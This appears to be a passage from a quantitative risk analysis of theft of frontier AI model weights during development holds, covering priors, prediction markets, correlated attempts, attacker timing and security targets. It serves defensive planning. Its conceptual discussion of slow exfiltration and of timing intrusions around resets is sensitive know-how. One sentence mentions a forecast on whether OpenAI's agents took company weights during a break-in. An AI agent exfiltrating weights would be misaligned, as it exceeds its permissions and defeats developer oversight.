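The lower rows are plausible for state attackers, because RAND warns that most such intrusions go undiscovered for years and that detected cases understate the threat. RAND's list of attack methods includes a few advanced ones, used by some states, for which it had no public evidence and relied on several experts' testimony that real cases exist.

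A thief who wants to keep an advantage also has no reason to reveal the theft. A criminal who posts the weights online or demands a ransom makes the theft public, while a state that runs the model on its own computers does not. Public cases are therefore better evidence about open thefts than about secret ones, and the OC5 operations that worry developers most are probably secret.

The developer may also be unable to tell whether its weights have been stolen. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former and current OpenAI staff said the company's controls were so loose that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. The complaints concern technical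 information in general, and a set of weights is far larger than a design document. But loose internal access also makes misuse harder to spot, because an unusual request looks much like a normal one.

The size of frontier weights is the best reason to treat the absence of known theft as evidence that none has occurred. RAND notes that these weights take up terabytes of storage and are likely to grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A developer that limits and logs all outgoing data might notice a theft within hours. It can treat having detected no theft as stronger evidence than an outsider could, provided that the logs cover every copy and the thief cannot alter them.

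Poor detection also reduces how much a developer learns during a hold. Assume the same mixture of 0.01 and 0.10 per month, but with only a 50% chance that a theft in the first year is discovered by the end of it. After 12 months without a known theft, the chance that the rate is 0.10 is 40.8%, compared with 25.4% under perfect detection, and the expected rate is 0.047 per month instead of 0.033. There is also a 25.5% chance that someone has already stolen the weights. A developer that treats the absence of a known theft as proof of safety underestimates the future rate and ignores the theft that may have happened.

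### How far the prior decides the answer

To get a probability of theft from an empty record, an analyst has to start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the record came in. A convenient family of priors works like an imaginary record of a thefts in b developer-years. After n real developer-years without a theft, the analyst adds n to b and leaves a unchanged. The theft probability for a new hold of T years is then

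theft probability = 1 − ((b + n) / (b + n + T))^a

The table applies this to a five-year hold after 15 developer-years without a known theft. The optimist's prior corresponds to one theft in 100 years and the pessimist's to three in ten years. The other two priors are standard choices for analysts who want to assume little. A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible and corresponds to one theft in zero years. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates, corresponds to half a theft in zero years.

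| Prior | Before the record | After it, if all thefts are public | After it, if half are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Jeffreys | Undefined | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Flat | Undefined | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Pessimist | 70.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

Given the same fifteen years with no known theft, the optimist's estimate is 4.2% and the pessimist's is 42.1%, a tenfold difference. The record lowers the pessimist's estimate a lot but barely changes the optimist's, because the optimist already expected such a record.

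The two standard priors give results that differ by almost a factor of two, and neither is really neutral. The flat prior, for instance, assigns the same probability to a rate between 5 and 6 thefts per year as to one between 0 and 1, which few people would accept.

A better prior would come from evidence about attackers and defences, such as the expected number of attempts per year and the results of realistic test attacks. That evidence is also weak, but people can examine and dispute it. With so little data, the final percentage mostly reflects the prior, so analysts should report both.

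### Prediction markets on announced theft

Prediction markets can combine many people's judgements into one price, which could be an alternative to choosing a prior. On 9 May 2026, the price on Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* implied a 41% chance that a lab would announce a weight theft before 2027. However, Manifold uses play money, and traders had staked little of it on this question, so the price may reflect the views of only a few people.

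The question resolves as yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the attacker stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. Thefts that the lab doesn't detect or disclose would not count, nor would thefts from other developers. A theft by a bribed employee who carried the weights out on a disk might not qualify as a cyberattack.

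Other differences push the price up. The attack can have happened at any time since the market opened, so an announcement in December could reveal a much earlier theft. The stolen model also doesn't have to be the lab's best. An analyst therefore can't treat 41% as either a lower or an upper limit on the chance of a frontier theft during 2026.

It is still useful to convert the price into a rate. A 41% chance over the remaining 236 days of the year corresponds to 0.82 announcements per year across the four labs, or about 0.20 per lab. This per-lab rate equals the upper bound from 15 developer-years without a theft. If the rate had been that high throughout, the chance of seeing no theft in those 15 developer-years would have been only about 5%.

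The traders may have expected the hazard to rise sharply, or expected labs to become more open about breaches. The price may also have been too high. If the price was right and only half of all thefts lead to an announcement, the theft rate would be about 0.41 per lab per year, and a five-year hold would have an 87% chance of theft. These estimates depend on the assumption about announcements as much as estimates from the historical record do.

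Questions about blame are narrower still. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...*, which runs until 2030, requires confirmation that the weights left the organisation and an authoritative source that publicly names a Russian actor, so a confirmed theft by an unknown thief would not count. But the question does count a snapshot from a training run that was at least 70% complete, which might not be a finished, usable model.

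The same gap between an event and its confirmation affects Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*, a question about whether OpenAI's agents took any of the company's weights during the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. If they thought investigators would confirm such a theft only one time in three, that 7% would imply a 21% chance that it had happened.

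## Why repeated attempts are not independent

Experts can usually picture one attempt to steal the weights more easily than a rate per year. To get from one attempt to many, analysts often use the formula

theft probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. Ten attempts at 5% each give 40.1%. That is the right answer for ten throws of a twenty-sided die. But an attacker may learn from a failure, a developer that notices it may fix the weakness, and several attempts may depend on the same flaw.

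### What the formula assumes

The formula requires a fixed number of attempts, each with the same chance of success. It also requires that attackers learn nothing from failure, that no common cause makes attempts succeed or fail together, and that the developer leaves its defences unchanged.

Uncertainty about the number of attempts makes a moderate difference. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give a theft probability of 40.1%. If there is instead an even chance that a state never goes after the weights and an even chance that it makes twenty attempts, the average is still ten, but the theft probability falls to 32.1%. Unequal chances of success across attempts matter less if the analyst knows them in advance. For example, five attempts at 1% and five at 9% give 40.7%.

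Learning, common causes and changing defences can do much more damage, because they make the chance of success on one attempt depend on how the earlier ones went. The correct formula is then

theft probability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ is the chance that the second succeeds if the first failed, and pₙ is the chance that the last succeeds if all the others failed. The product has the same form as the one for monthly chances of theft, and it holds however strongly the attempts affect one another.

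Multiplying the chances of surviving each attempt is valid as long as each chance is conditional on the earlier attempts having failed. The mistake is to estimate p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for an attacker who hasn't tried anything yet and then use it for one who has already failed nine times.

### Ten attempts that start at 5%

The table compares four cases in which the first attempt has a 5% chance of success.

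| Case | Chance on the tenth attempt if nine have failed | Theft probability after three attempts | Theft probability after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% |
| Attacker gains 2 percentage points after each failure | 23% | 19.6% | 78.4% |
| Defender halves the chance after each failure | 0.01% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| All attempts face the same unknown weakness | 2.6% | 13.1% | 30.7% |

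The learning attacker's chance of success averages 14% per attempt over the ten attempts. Using that average in the usual formula gives 77.9%, very close to the correct answer, so almost all of the error comes from using the starting chance for every attempt.

If the developer halves the chance of success after each failed attempt, most of the risk comes from the first attempt, and the total probability of theft is only 9.7% even with unlimited attempts. Assuming that the chance halves each time is generous to the developer, because it requires every failure to reveal something the developer can fix.

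In the last case, nobody learns or changes anything, but the developer doesn't know how good its defences are. Its uncertainty about p follows a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. There is a one-in-three chance that p is below 1% and a 16% chance that it is above 10%. Each failure is evidence that the defences are good, as in the mixtures used for an unknown hazard rate. After m failures, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.5 / (10 + m), so it falls from 5% on the first attempt to 2.6% on the tenth.

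A developer would find it hard to tell these four cases apart early on. The probability of three failures in a row is between 80% and 92% in all of them, so three failures are weak evidence about whether the final risk is 10% or 78%. The sizes of the gains and losses are also invented. Nobody has measured how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt on a frontier model's weights.

### Attempts that share a cause

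Suppose a storage system has twenty possible routes in and exactly one of them is open, but nobody knows which. An attempt on any single route has a 5% chance of success. The chance that ten attempts succeed depends on how the attacker chooses the routes:

- **The same route every time:** 5%, because nine of the attempts add nothing.
- **A random route each time, with no record of earlier choices:** 40.1%, as in the independence formula.
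- **A different route each time:** 50%, because the attacker covers half of the routes.

These figures include the lowest and highest possible results. If each of ten attempts has an overall 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 5% and 50%, however the attempts are related. It can't be lower than the chance for any one attempt or higher than the sum of the chances for all ten. The attacker in the table who reaches 78.4% is outside this range because the later attempts have a chance above 5%.

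The independence formula therefore gives a result much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom. The same is true for Shaffer and Voicu's fifteen flaws in one web framework. Independent flaws give 26%, fully linked flaws give 2%, and no kind of link can give more than 30%. Shaffer and Voicu call independence the main simplification in this part of their model and note that it distorts the result less when the flaws are spread over more separate components. With five components, each containing three fully linked flaws, the result would be 9.6%.

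Assuming independence causes the opposite error for layers of defence. Shaffer and Voicu multiply the chances that an attack gets past each safeguard, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would then let through 1%. If both rely on the same login system and fail together, they let through 10%. An analyst who assumes independence everywhere may overstate the effect of many attempts and understate the chance that any one of them succeeds, and the two errors need not cancel.

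Da, Xu and Xu (2014) include a common cause in their model of a computer network, in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*. An attack succeeds against a computer if it is stronger than the computer's defences. The strength and timing of attacks depend on the environment, such as how many neighbouring computers attackers already control. Attacks are independent in any given environment, but the environment varies at random, so one strong attack is a sign of a hostile environment in which another is likely.

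Da and colleagues found that the mathematics is easier when defences are either very effective or poor than when they are in between. Their model describes common causes better than the usual formula does, but its attackers do not study why an attempt failed and adjust the next one, so it would not reproduce the rise to 78.4%.

### Evidence on learning from failure

There is no public record of repeated attempts to steal frontier weights, so the evidence on whether attackers learn from failure comes from other fields. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-up companies and 170,350 terrorist attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it killed at least one person.

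Yin and colleagues found that performance improved during runs of failures in all three fields, from the first attempt to the second-to-last, although the result for start-ups fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Such improvement would not occur if success were only a matter of luck. But long runs of failures were more common than even luck would predict, and they would be rare if everyone learned steadily.

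To explain both results, Yin and colleagues propose a model in which an attempt has many components. For each component, a group either makes a new version or reuses the best one from its last few attempts. A group that looks back at too few attempts loses its good versions and stops improving. A group that looks back at more than a threshold number keeps them and gets steadily better and faster. Two nearly identical groups can therefore have very different prospects if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

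The data fit this account fairly well. Groups that eventually succeeded and groups that never did had similar first-attempt results and similar numbers of failures. But the successful groups made their attempts at shorter and shorter intervals, while the others did not speed up. This difference was visible early in the sequence of attempts.

A developer may therefore learn more from the gaps between failed attempts than from the number of failures. Ten failures by a group that returns sooner each time are a worse sign than ten at a steady pace. To measure these gaps, the developer would have to detect the failures and attribute them to the same group. The comparison also has limits, because killing one person is much easier than copying a guarded model, and a failed intrusion may not reveal to the attacker what went wrong.

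A better-known study of repeated attacks is Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*. It looked at the days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. The intervals between these days followed a progress curve, a formula that engineers use for factory workers who get faster with practice:

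nth interval = first interval × n^(−b)

If b is 0.5 and the first interval is 100 days, the fourth is 50 days and the hundredth is 10. Provinces with a longer first interval tended to have a higher b, so Johnson and colleagues could use the first interval alone to forecast the later ones. For a first interval of 100 days, their fitted line gives a b of 0.57 and a tenth interval of 27 days.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as an arms race in which the insurgents' lead over the military moves up and down like a running total of coin tosses. After n steps, such a lead is typically about the square root of n, which corresponds to a b of 0.5. b would be near 0 if the military matched every advance immediately, and 1 or more if it never responded. The actual values were widely scattered around 0.5, and in Iraq the intervals began to lengthen around the time of the US troop surge.

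This only weakly supports a rising chance of weight theft. The study counted only fatal days, so it leaves out the failures from which insurgents may have learned. About half of the provinces had too few fatal days to be included, and Johnson and colleagues interpret these as places where the military was ahead. The progress curve also starts at the first success, which is when a holding period ends. Holm's finding that the time between intrusions on computers shrank is of limited use for the same reason.

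The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) argues that a group's size determines how often it attacks, rather than its lead in an arms race. In a model of weight theft, a growing group would make more attempts per year, while a learning group would have a better chance on each attempt. Either would raise the hazard, but the developer would need a different defence against each. Neuhaus and Plattner looked for the same arms-race pattern in the intervals between security fixes to Mozilla and Apache software. The intervals did grow over time, but only very roughly, and the data did not support the formula.

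### Attackers who keep using old methods

Many attackers don't adapt quickly. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. They argue that an attacker who wants to infect large numbers of ordinary computers should keep using an old exploit until patches have removed so many targets that it is no longer profitable, because a new exploit has a high initial cost and continuing to use an old one costs little.

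The records fit this account. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, an earlier version of the paper, compared repeated attacks on the same software. A repeat attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after more than two years, and attackers took three to four years to change their methods completely.

If these attackers tried to steal weights, they would mostly be repeating a method that no longer works. Once the developer has patched a flaw, a hundred attempts to exploit it are little more likely to succeed than one. An analyst who treats those attempts as independent would greatly overstate the risk.

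But Allodi and colleagues distinguish these mass attackers from highly specialised groups that go after a few valuable targets. Such a group can study one developer, find suitable undisclosed flaws and tailor its operation to that developer's systems. The study therefore gives little reassurance about the states that worry AI developers most. Its explanation also depends on exploits being expensive to develop, which may change as AI systems take over more of that work.

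### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism researchers have argued for years about whether methods designed for accidents can deal with intelligent attackers. A National Research Council committee reviewed the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. In its 2008 report, the committee objected that the department had treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. It argued that intelligent adversaries respond to what defenders do and to what they expect defenders to do.

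Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic risk assessment, which commonly multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a failing machine. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike machines, can act on the analyst's estimates.

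Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and choose the third, which would make any ranking wrong about the most likely attack. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whatever they ranked first, so a random ranking would be as accurate as a careful one.

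Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, saving 900,000 lives if that attack happens, or partly against both, saving 800,000 whichever happens. Under the usual analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

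But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work:

1. There is a 60% chance that B will work. The attacker then chooses B.
2. There is a 40% chance that it won't. The attacker then switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time.
3. Protecting only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives.
4. Protecting partly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000 lives.

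The example shows that the simple recommendation is wrong, but it uses an ordinary probability calculation, in which the defender reaches the better answer by averaging over what the attacker might discover. Ezell and colleagues were therefore right that probability can describe an intelligent attacker. Their suggestion that nothing special is involved is less well supported, because the defender first has to know what the attacker can find out.

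That became the main point of disagreement. Ezell responded that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in a second article, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work acceptably across a range of plausible attack probabilities instead of relying on a single estimate.

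The second article also warns against judging a forecast by its overall accuracy. It quotes an evaluation of a US system for predicting political crises, in which very simple models came close to the accuracy target by assuming that the past would continue. Such models miss the start of every new conflict. Similarly, someone who predicted "no theft" every month would have an excellent public record so far but would give no warning of the first theft.

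The argument favours testing a plan to prevent weight theft against several kinds of attacker. A developer might estimate that an attack has a 5% chance of success over the network and a 1% chance through its staff, then spend its whole budget on the network. An attacker who discovers that a particular employee is in debt would have a better than 1% chance of succeeding through staff.

### Attackers who choose their moment

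An attacker can also choose when to attack. Brown and Cox describe one who checks the chance of success every day and attacks only when it reaches a set threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. The average chance of success is then misleading, because the attacker chooses a day when the chance is higher than average.

For example, suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success in most months, but each month has an independent 1-in-12 chance of an unpatched flaw or a careless change that raises it to 40%. An attacker who makes a single attempt at an arbitrary time has a 5.2% chance of success. If the attacker can recognise a good month and waits for one, the chance of theft from a single attempt is 25.9% over a one-year hold and 38.3% over three years.

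A long holding period helps a patient attacker, particularly if the model stays valuable. The developer would see no attempts while the attacker waits, so a quiet period would not mean that nobody was interested. A planned move to a new data centre could be especially dangerous, because an attacker who knows the date can prepare for it.

The progress curve has an exception. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that, in the average series leading up to a very deadly attack, the intervals between attacks shortened in the first half and lengthened in the second, possibly because larger attacks take longer to prepare. If so, a lull after a series of failed attempts on the weights might mean that the attacker is preparing a larger one.

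Van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest devised a game called FlipIt to study timing when neither side can see what the other is doing. Two players compete for control of something, such as a server. Either can move to take control at any time, but a player doesn't normally know who is in control until making a move. Players earn points for time in control and lose points for each move. Allodi and colleagues note that attackers in the game can follow a fixed schedule or adapt to the defender's decisions.

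During a hold, the developer might replace all passwords and rebuild the servers, which would evict any intruder. Suppose a thief needs 20 days of uninterrupted access to copy the weights out slowly enough to avoid notice. The table gives the chance that one intrusion lasts long enough.

| Timing of the developer's resets | Thief enters at a random moment | Thief enters just after a reset |
|---|---|---|
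| Exactly every 30 days | 33.3% | 100% |
| At random, every 30 days on average | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Exactly every 15 days | 0% | 0% |
| At random, every 15 days on average | 26.4% | 26.4% |

A predictable 30-day schedule works better than random resets against a thief who doesn't know the schedule, because random resets leave some long gaps. It works worse if the thief knows the schedule and can time the theft around it. The best option in the table is a fixed schedule with intervals shorter than the time the thief needs, even if the thief knows the schedule.

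In FlipIt, a player who loses control for a short time loses only a few points and can win control back. Weight theft differs because, although short intrusions during a hold may do no harm, one that lasts long enough to copy the weights is irreversible. The 15-day schedule also works only if the thief has to start again after each reset. The weights don't change during a hold, so a thief who keeps the parts already copied could finish over several intrusions.

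### Whether a thief gets only one chance

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that attackers might have just "one chance" because AI companies would strengthen their security in response to a theft. But he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, because security is hard.

When estimating the risk to a held model, only the effect of failed attempts on later ones matters, because one successful theft is enough. If the developer always noticed the first failure and then made theft impossible, ten planned attempts with a 5% chance each would carry a total risk of 5%, rather than the 40.1% they would carry if they were independent. But an attacker who expected this would prepare longer and wait for better odds, and a single attempt with a 40% chance of success carries about the same risk as ten independent attempts at 5%.

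The developer can respond only to failures it detects. The next table uses the earlier example of an attacker whose chance of success starts at 5% and rises by 2 percentage points after each failure. Once the developer detects a failure, it permanently changes its defences. A strong response lowers the chance of success to 1% on every later attempt. A weak response only cancels what the attacker has learned, so every later attempt has a 5% chance of success.

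| Chance of detecting each failure | Theft probability over ten attempts, strong response | Theft probability over ten attempts, weak response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 37.4% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 19.4% | 42.4% |
| 80% | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| 100% | 13.2% | 40.1% |

If the developer detects no failed attempts, only the attacker learns from them. Detecting even one failure in five more than halves the risk if the developer responds strongly, because the developer will probably detect at least one failure in a long series. The benefit would be smaller against an attacker who needs only two or three attempts. If the developer detects every failure but responds weakly, the risk is the same as if the attempts were independent, but only because the developer's fixes exactly offset the attacker's learning.

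A developer may also overestimate how many failures it detects. Shaffer and Voicu point out that a safeguard's own logs contain only the attacks it noticed. If it catches 70% of attacks and misses the rest, it will appear from the logs to stop almost all of them. They recommend realistic test attacks as a partial remedy, because the testers know how many attempts they made. Tests are less useful for methods the testers haven't thought of.

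The chance of a second theft matters because the developer may also want to hold back its next model. That chance depends on whether the developer detected the first theft. Suppose the chance of a second theft within a year is 5% if the developer noticed the first and responded well, and 60% if it noticed nothing and the thief still has access. The overall chance is then 10.5% if the developer would notice 90% of thefts, and 54.5% if it would notice only 10%.

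Anyone who expects only one theft is therefore assuming that the developer discovers it and closes the route before the thief can return. Limiting outbound data might be a quick way to make a second theft harder because the weights are so large, but it would work less well for a smaller model or one the thief could compress.

A thief who expects the developer to respond also has a reason to keep the theft secret. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react in a recognisable way to a secret phrase. If someone offered the public a suspiciously similar model, the developer could enter the phrase to check whether it was a stolen copy. The developer could not run this check if a state used the model only on its own computers.

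## Published security targets carried over to multi-year holds

An analyst can turn a security target into a theft probability only if the target includes the defender's chance of success and a period. RAND's levels include neither. If "likely" in their definitions means a 90% chance of stopping one operation, five independent operations during a hold give a theft probability of 41.0%, and if it means 70%, the probability is 83.2%. Two other published targets have numbers, but both cover much less time than a five-year hold.

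### A two-month target and a two-year target

Dean published his security forecast in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. He defines a level of weight security for each of RAND's attacker classes. A developer reaches a level when it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the corresponding class to steal its weights in under two months. For the top level, WSL5, the attempt is an OC5 operation, which only the most capable states can mount.

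The two-year target comes from a comment on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The commenter argued that developers will need protection against states once AI makes AI research ten times faster. When another reader objected that no such protection exists, the commenter defined it as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. The commenter thought this roughly corresponds to RAND's SL5, but RAND gives no such figure.

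If the hazard is constant, Dean's target of a 95% chance of keeping the weights for two months is less strict than the LessWrong definition's 80–90% over two years. A developer that only just meets Dean's target has a 46.0% chance of losing its weights within two years, compared with 10–20% under the LessWrong definition. To meet the LessWrong definition, the developer would need a 98.2–99.1% chance of keeping its weights through any two months.

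### Extending the targets to five years

To extend a target, an analyst converts it into a cumulative hazard and scales that up to the length of the hold. For Dean's target and a five-year hold:

1. A 95% chance of success over two months is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.95), or 0.0513.
2. Five years contain 30 periods of two months, so a Weibull hazard multiplies this by 30^k.
3. With k at 0.605, the multiplier is 7.8, the cumulative hazard is 0.40 and the theft probability is 33%.
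4. With a constant hazard, the multiplier is 30 and the theft probability is 79%.
5. With k at 1.5, the multiplier is 164 and theft is almost certain.

| Target | Length of hold | Falling hazard, k = 0.605 | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% over two months | 12 months | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 95% over two months | 36 months | 26% | 60% | 98% |
| 95% over two months | 60 months | 33% | 79% | Over 99% |
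| 80–90% over two years | 12 months | 7–14% | 5–11% | 4–8% |
| 80–90% over two years | 36 months | 13–25% | 15–28% | 18–34% |
| 80–90% over two years | 60 months | 17–32% | 23–43% | 34–59% |

Both values of k are illustrative, because 0.605 is Shaffer and Voicu's estimate for individual software flaws and nobody has measured k for weight theft.

The assumed shape of the hazard rate matters much more for the two-month target because the analyst has to extend it thirtyfold, which gives a five-year theft probability anywhere from 33% to nearly 100%. The two-year target needs extending only two and a half times, and its 90% version gives a probability between 17% and 34%. A developer planning a five-year hold would therefore do best to set a five-year target and then debate whether its defences meet it.

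When the hold is shorter than the target's period, the order of the columns reverses. Over 12 months, the two-year target implies the lowest risk under a rising hazard, because most of the risk comes in the second year.

### One attempt or a steady series

Dean's definition describes a single attempt. Extending it to 60 months with a constant hazard means assuming that attempts follow one another without a break and that each has the same 5% chance of success. This could easily be wrong, because an OC5 operation can cost up to $1 billion and a state might mount one against a given developer only every few years.

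The next table keeps the 5% chance and changes only the number of attempts. It treats the attempts as independent, which is doubtful if attackers learn or defenders respond.

| Attempts during a five-year hold | Theft probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5, one a year | 22.6% |
| 10, two a year | 40.1% |
| 30, back to back | 78.5% |
| 60, from two states working back to back | 95.4% |

A poll reported by Dean gives a rough check on the back-to-back assumption. At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. If "most likely" means a probability of at least 50%, the combined theft rate for all US companies is at least 0.135 per year. Dean's target, extended with a constant hazard, implies 0.31 per year for a single company that has already reached WSL5. It would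 be odd for one very well-protected company to face more than twice the rate of a whole industry with weaker security. The back-to-back assumption therefore looks too pessimistic, unless the respondents meant a probability well above 50%.

The two-month limit can also make the target too easy to meet. Dean chose it for a scenario in which a model loses its lead within months, so a slow theft is worth little. He estimates that the leading model will take up 10 terabytes in April 2027, and that a thief would have to copy out 5 terabytes a month. During a five-year hold, a thief could take the same file at 167 gigabytes a month, one-thirtieth of that speed. A cap on outgoing data that stops a two-month theft might not stop a slower one, and OC5 operations can last for years.

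### Whether anyone can protect weights for two years

The LessWrong commenter who proposed the two-year definition thought developers were not on track to meet it and expected "a huge scramble". The reader who had objected replied that nobody could achieve even 80% protection over two years.

The disagreement began partly as a misunderstanding, because the reader took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals of any kind. The commenter explained that it meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. The reader still thought it unreasonable to expect a developer to protect "a file that's in use" for two years, and gave several reasons:

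- RAND's list of defences leaves out many standard espionage techniques.
- Developers would never accept the isolation and the supply-chain controls that RAND describes. In the reader's experience of formal security work, organisations that reject a necessary measure usually adopt a weak substitute and treat it as equivalent.
- Security strict enough to work would more or less shut a developer down, and the lead would pass to a rival that didn't bother.

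The policy researcher Brundage argues the opposite in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He expects developers to lose many of their research ideas to capable states, because an employee can pass one on in a sentence or two. But weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. A developer could therefore run the model inside a guarded data centre, let only certain kinds of queries and answers through the cables, and review anything unusual.

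Brundage also points to things that people protect while keeping them usable. Countries guard nuclear weapons closely but keep them ready for launch. The organisations that underpin secure internet connections routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions to a thief.

These precedents show that something can be strongly protected and still used regularly, but they don't establish an 80% chance over two years. Brundage gives no percentage or time period. A private key can stay inside a device that only signs messages, but safety researchers may need to examine a model's internal calculations. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) lists as an open question whether developers could continue to run models at SL5 at all.

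The objection that weights cannot be protected for two years is strongest for a model in daily use. During a hold, a developer can take the weights out of use altogether. This removes the main reason to think two years of protection is impossible, but the risk from insiders and the supply chain remains.

Few people expect developers to reach this level soon. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that, as of May 2025, aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. She informally estimated then that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Dean's scenario puts the leading US company at WSL3 in December 2026 and at WSL5 a year later, after China has stolen its best model and the US government has stepped in.

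The 27 workshop respondents were also doubtful. Most (63%) agreed that no company would successfully adopt SL5 for its weights without legal pressure or strong incentives and government help, and 56% rejected the idea that a government programme of more than $100 billion could bring a whole frontier developer to SL5 in under six months. In a separate poll in January 2025, ten participants put the chance that a cluster the size of Stargate, a very large US data centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5%. Both groups were small and made up of people who chose to attend events on AI security, so they may be more worried than other experts.

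A hold that began today would therefore probably start below both targets. If the developer needs a year to reach SL5 and faces a 3% chance of theft each month until then, the probability of theft is already 30.6% before either target applies.

### Working backwards from a risk budget

A developer can start from the theft risk it will accept over the whole hold, rather than from a security level, and work out what that requires. A limit of 10% over three years is a cumulative hazard of 0.105, which allows a theft chance of about 0.29% a month if the risk is spread evenly.

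A developer that only just met Dean's target would reach the 10% cumulative risk of theft in 4.1 months if the hazard were constant. It would take 6.6 months if k were 0.605 and 3.2 months if k were 1.5.

The table gives the highest chance of theft in the first two months that keeps the total within 10%. Dean's target allows 5%, which is too high in every case.

| Length of hold | Falling hazard, k = 0.605 | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, k = 1.5 |
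|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.71% |
| 36 months | 1.8% | 0.58% | 0.14% |
| 60 months | 1.3% | 0.35% | 0.06% |

The three-year risk budget has to cover everything that happens during the hold. A one-off 5% risk of theft while moving the weights to a vault uses almost half of it and leaves 0.15% for each month. If three developers pause together and a government wants at most a 10% chance of theft from any of them, each developer can have only about a 0.10% risk a month. A developer that expects five independent attempts a year can allow each one a 0.70% chance of success.

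It is much harder to show that a developer is keeping to its budget. A rate of 0.29% a month is about 0.035 per year. By the rule of three, the industry would need about 85 developer-years without a theft before the 95% upper bound on the theft rate fell to that level, and more if some thefts go unnoticed.

Participants in the January 2025 poll gave a 46.9% chance that, if a state stole model weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. If the chance of discovery stayed the same every month, the average delay before discovery would be 1.6 months. That is far shorter than RAND's experience with state intrusions would suggest. A government that did discover a theft might also not tell anyone.

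### The cost of one more month

Holds often end later than planned, so a developer also needs to know how much an extension would raise the probability of theft. The three hazards in the following table all give a 10% probability of theft over three years. Each figure is the probability of theft in that month if the weights have not been stolen before it begins.

| Month of the hold | Falling hazard, k = 0.605 | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, k = 1.5 |
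|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1.20% | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| Month 13 | 0.27% | 0.29% | 0.26% |
| Month 37 | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| Month 61 | 0.14% | 0.29% | 0.57% |

At the start of the second year, another month adds almost the same risk of theft under all three hazard shapes. After three years without a theft, another month adds two and a half times as much risk under the rising hazard as under the falling one. A full fourth year would add a 2.0% risk under the falling hazard, 3.5% under the constant one and 5.5% under the rising one.

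Whether the extension is worthwhile depends on what the developer gains from it. Suppose another month of safety research after the third year would lower the chance of a disaster at release by 0.3 percentage points, and a theft would do as much harm as that disaster. The extra month is then clearly worthwhile if the hazard rate is falling, roughly neutral if it is constant, and a mistake if it is rising. If a theft would do only a fifth as much harm, the month is worthwhile in all three cases.

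### Real and proposed holds

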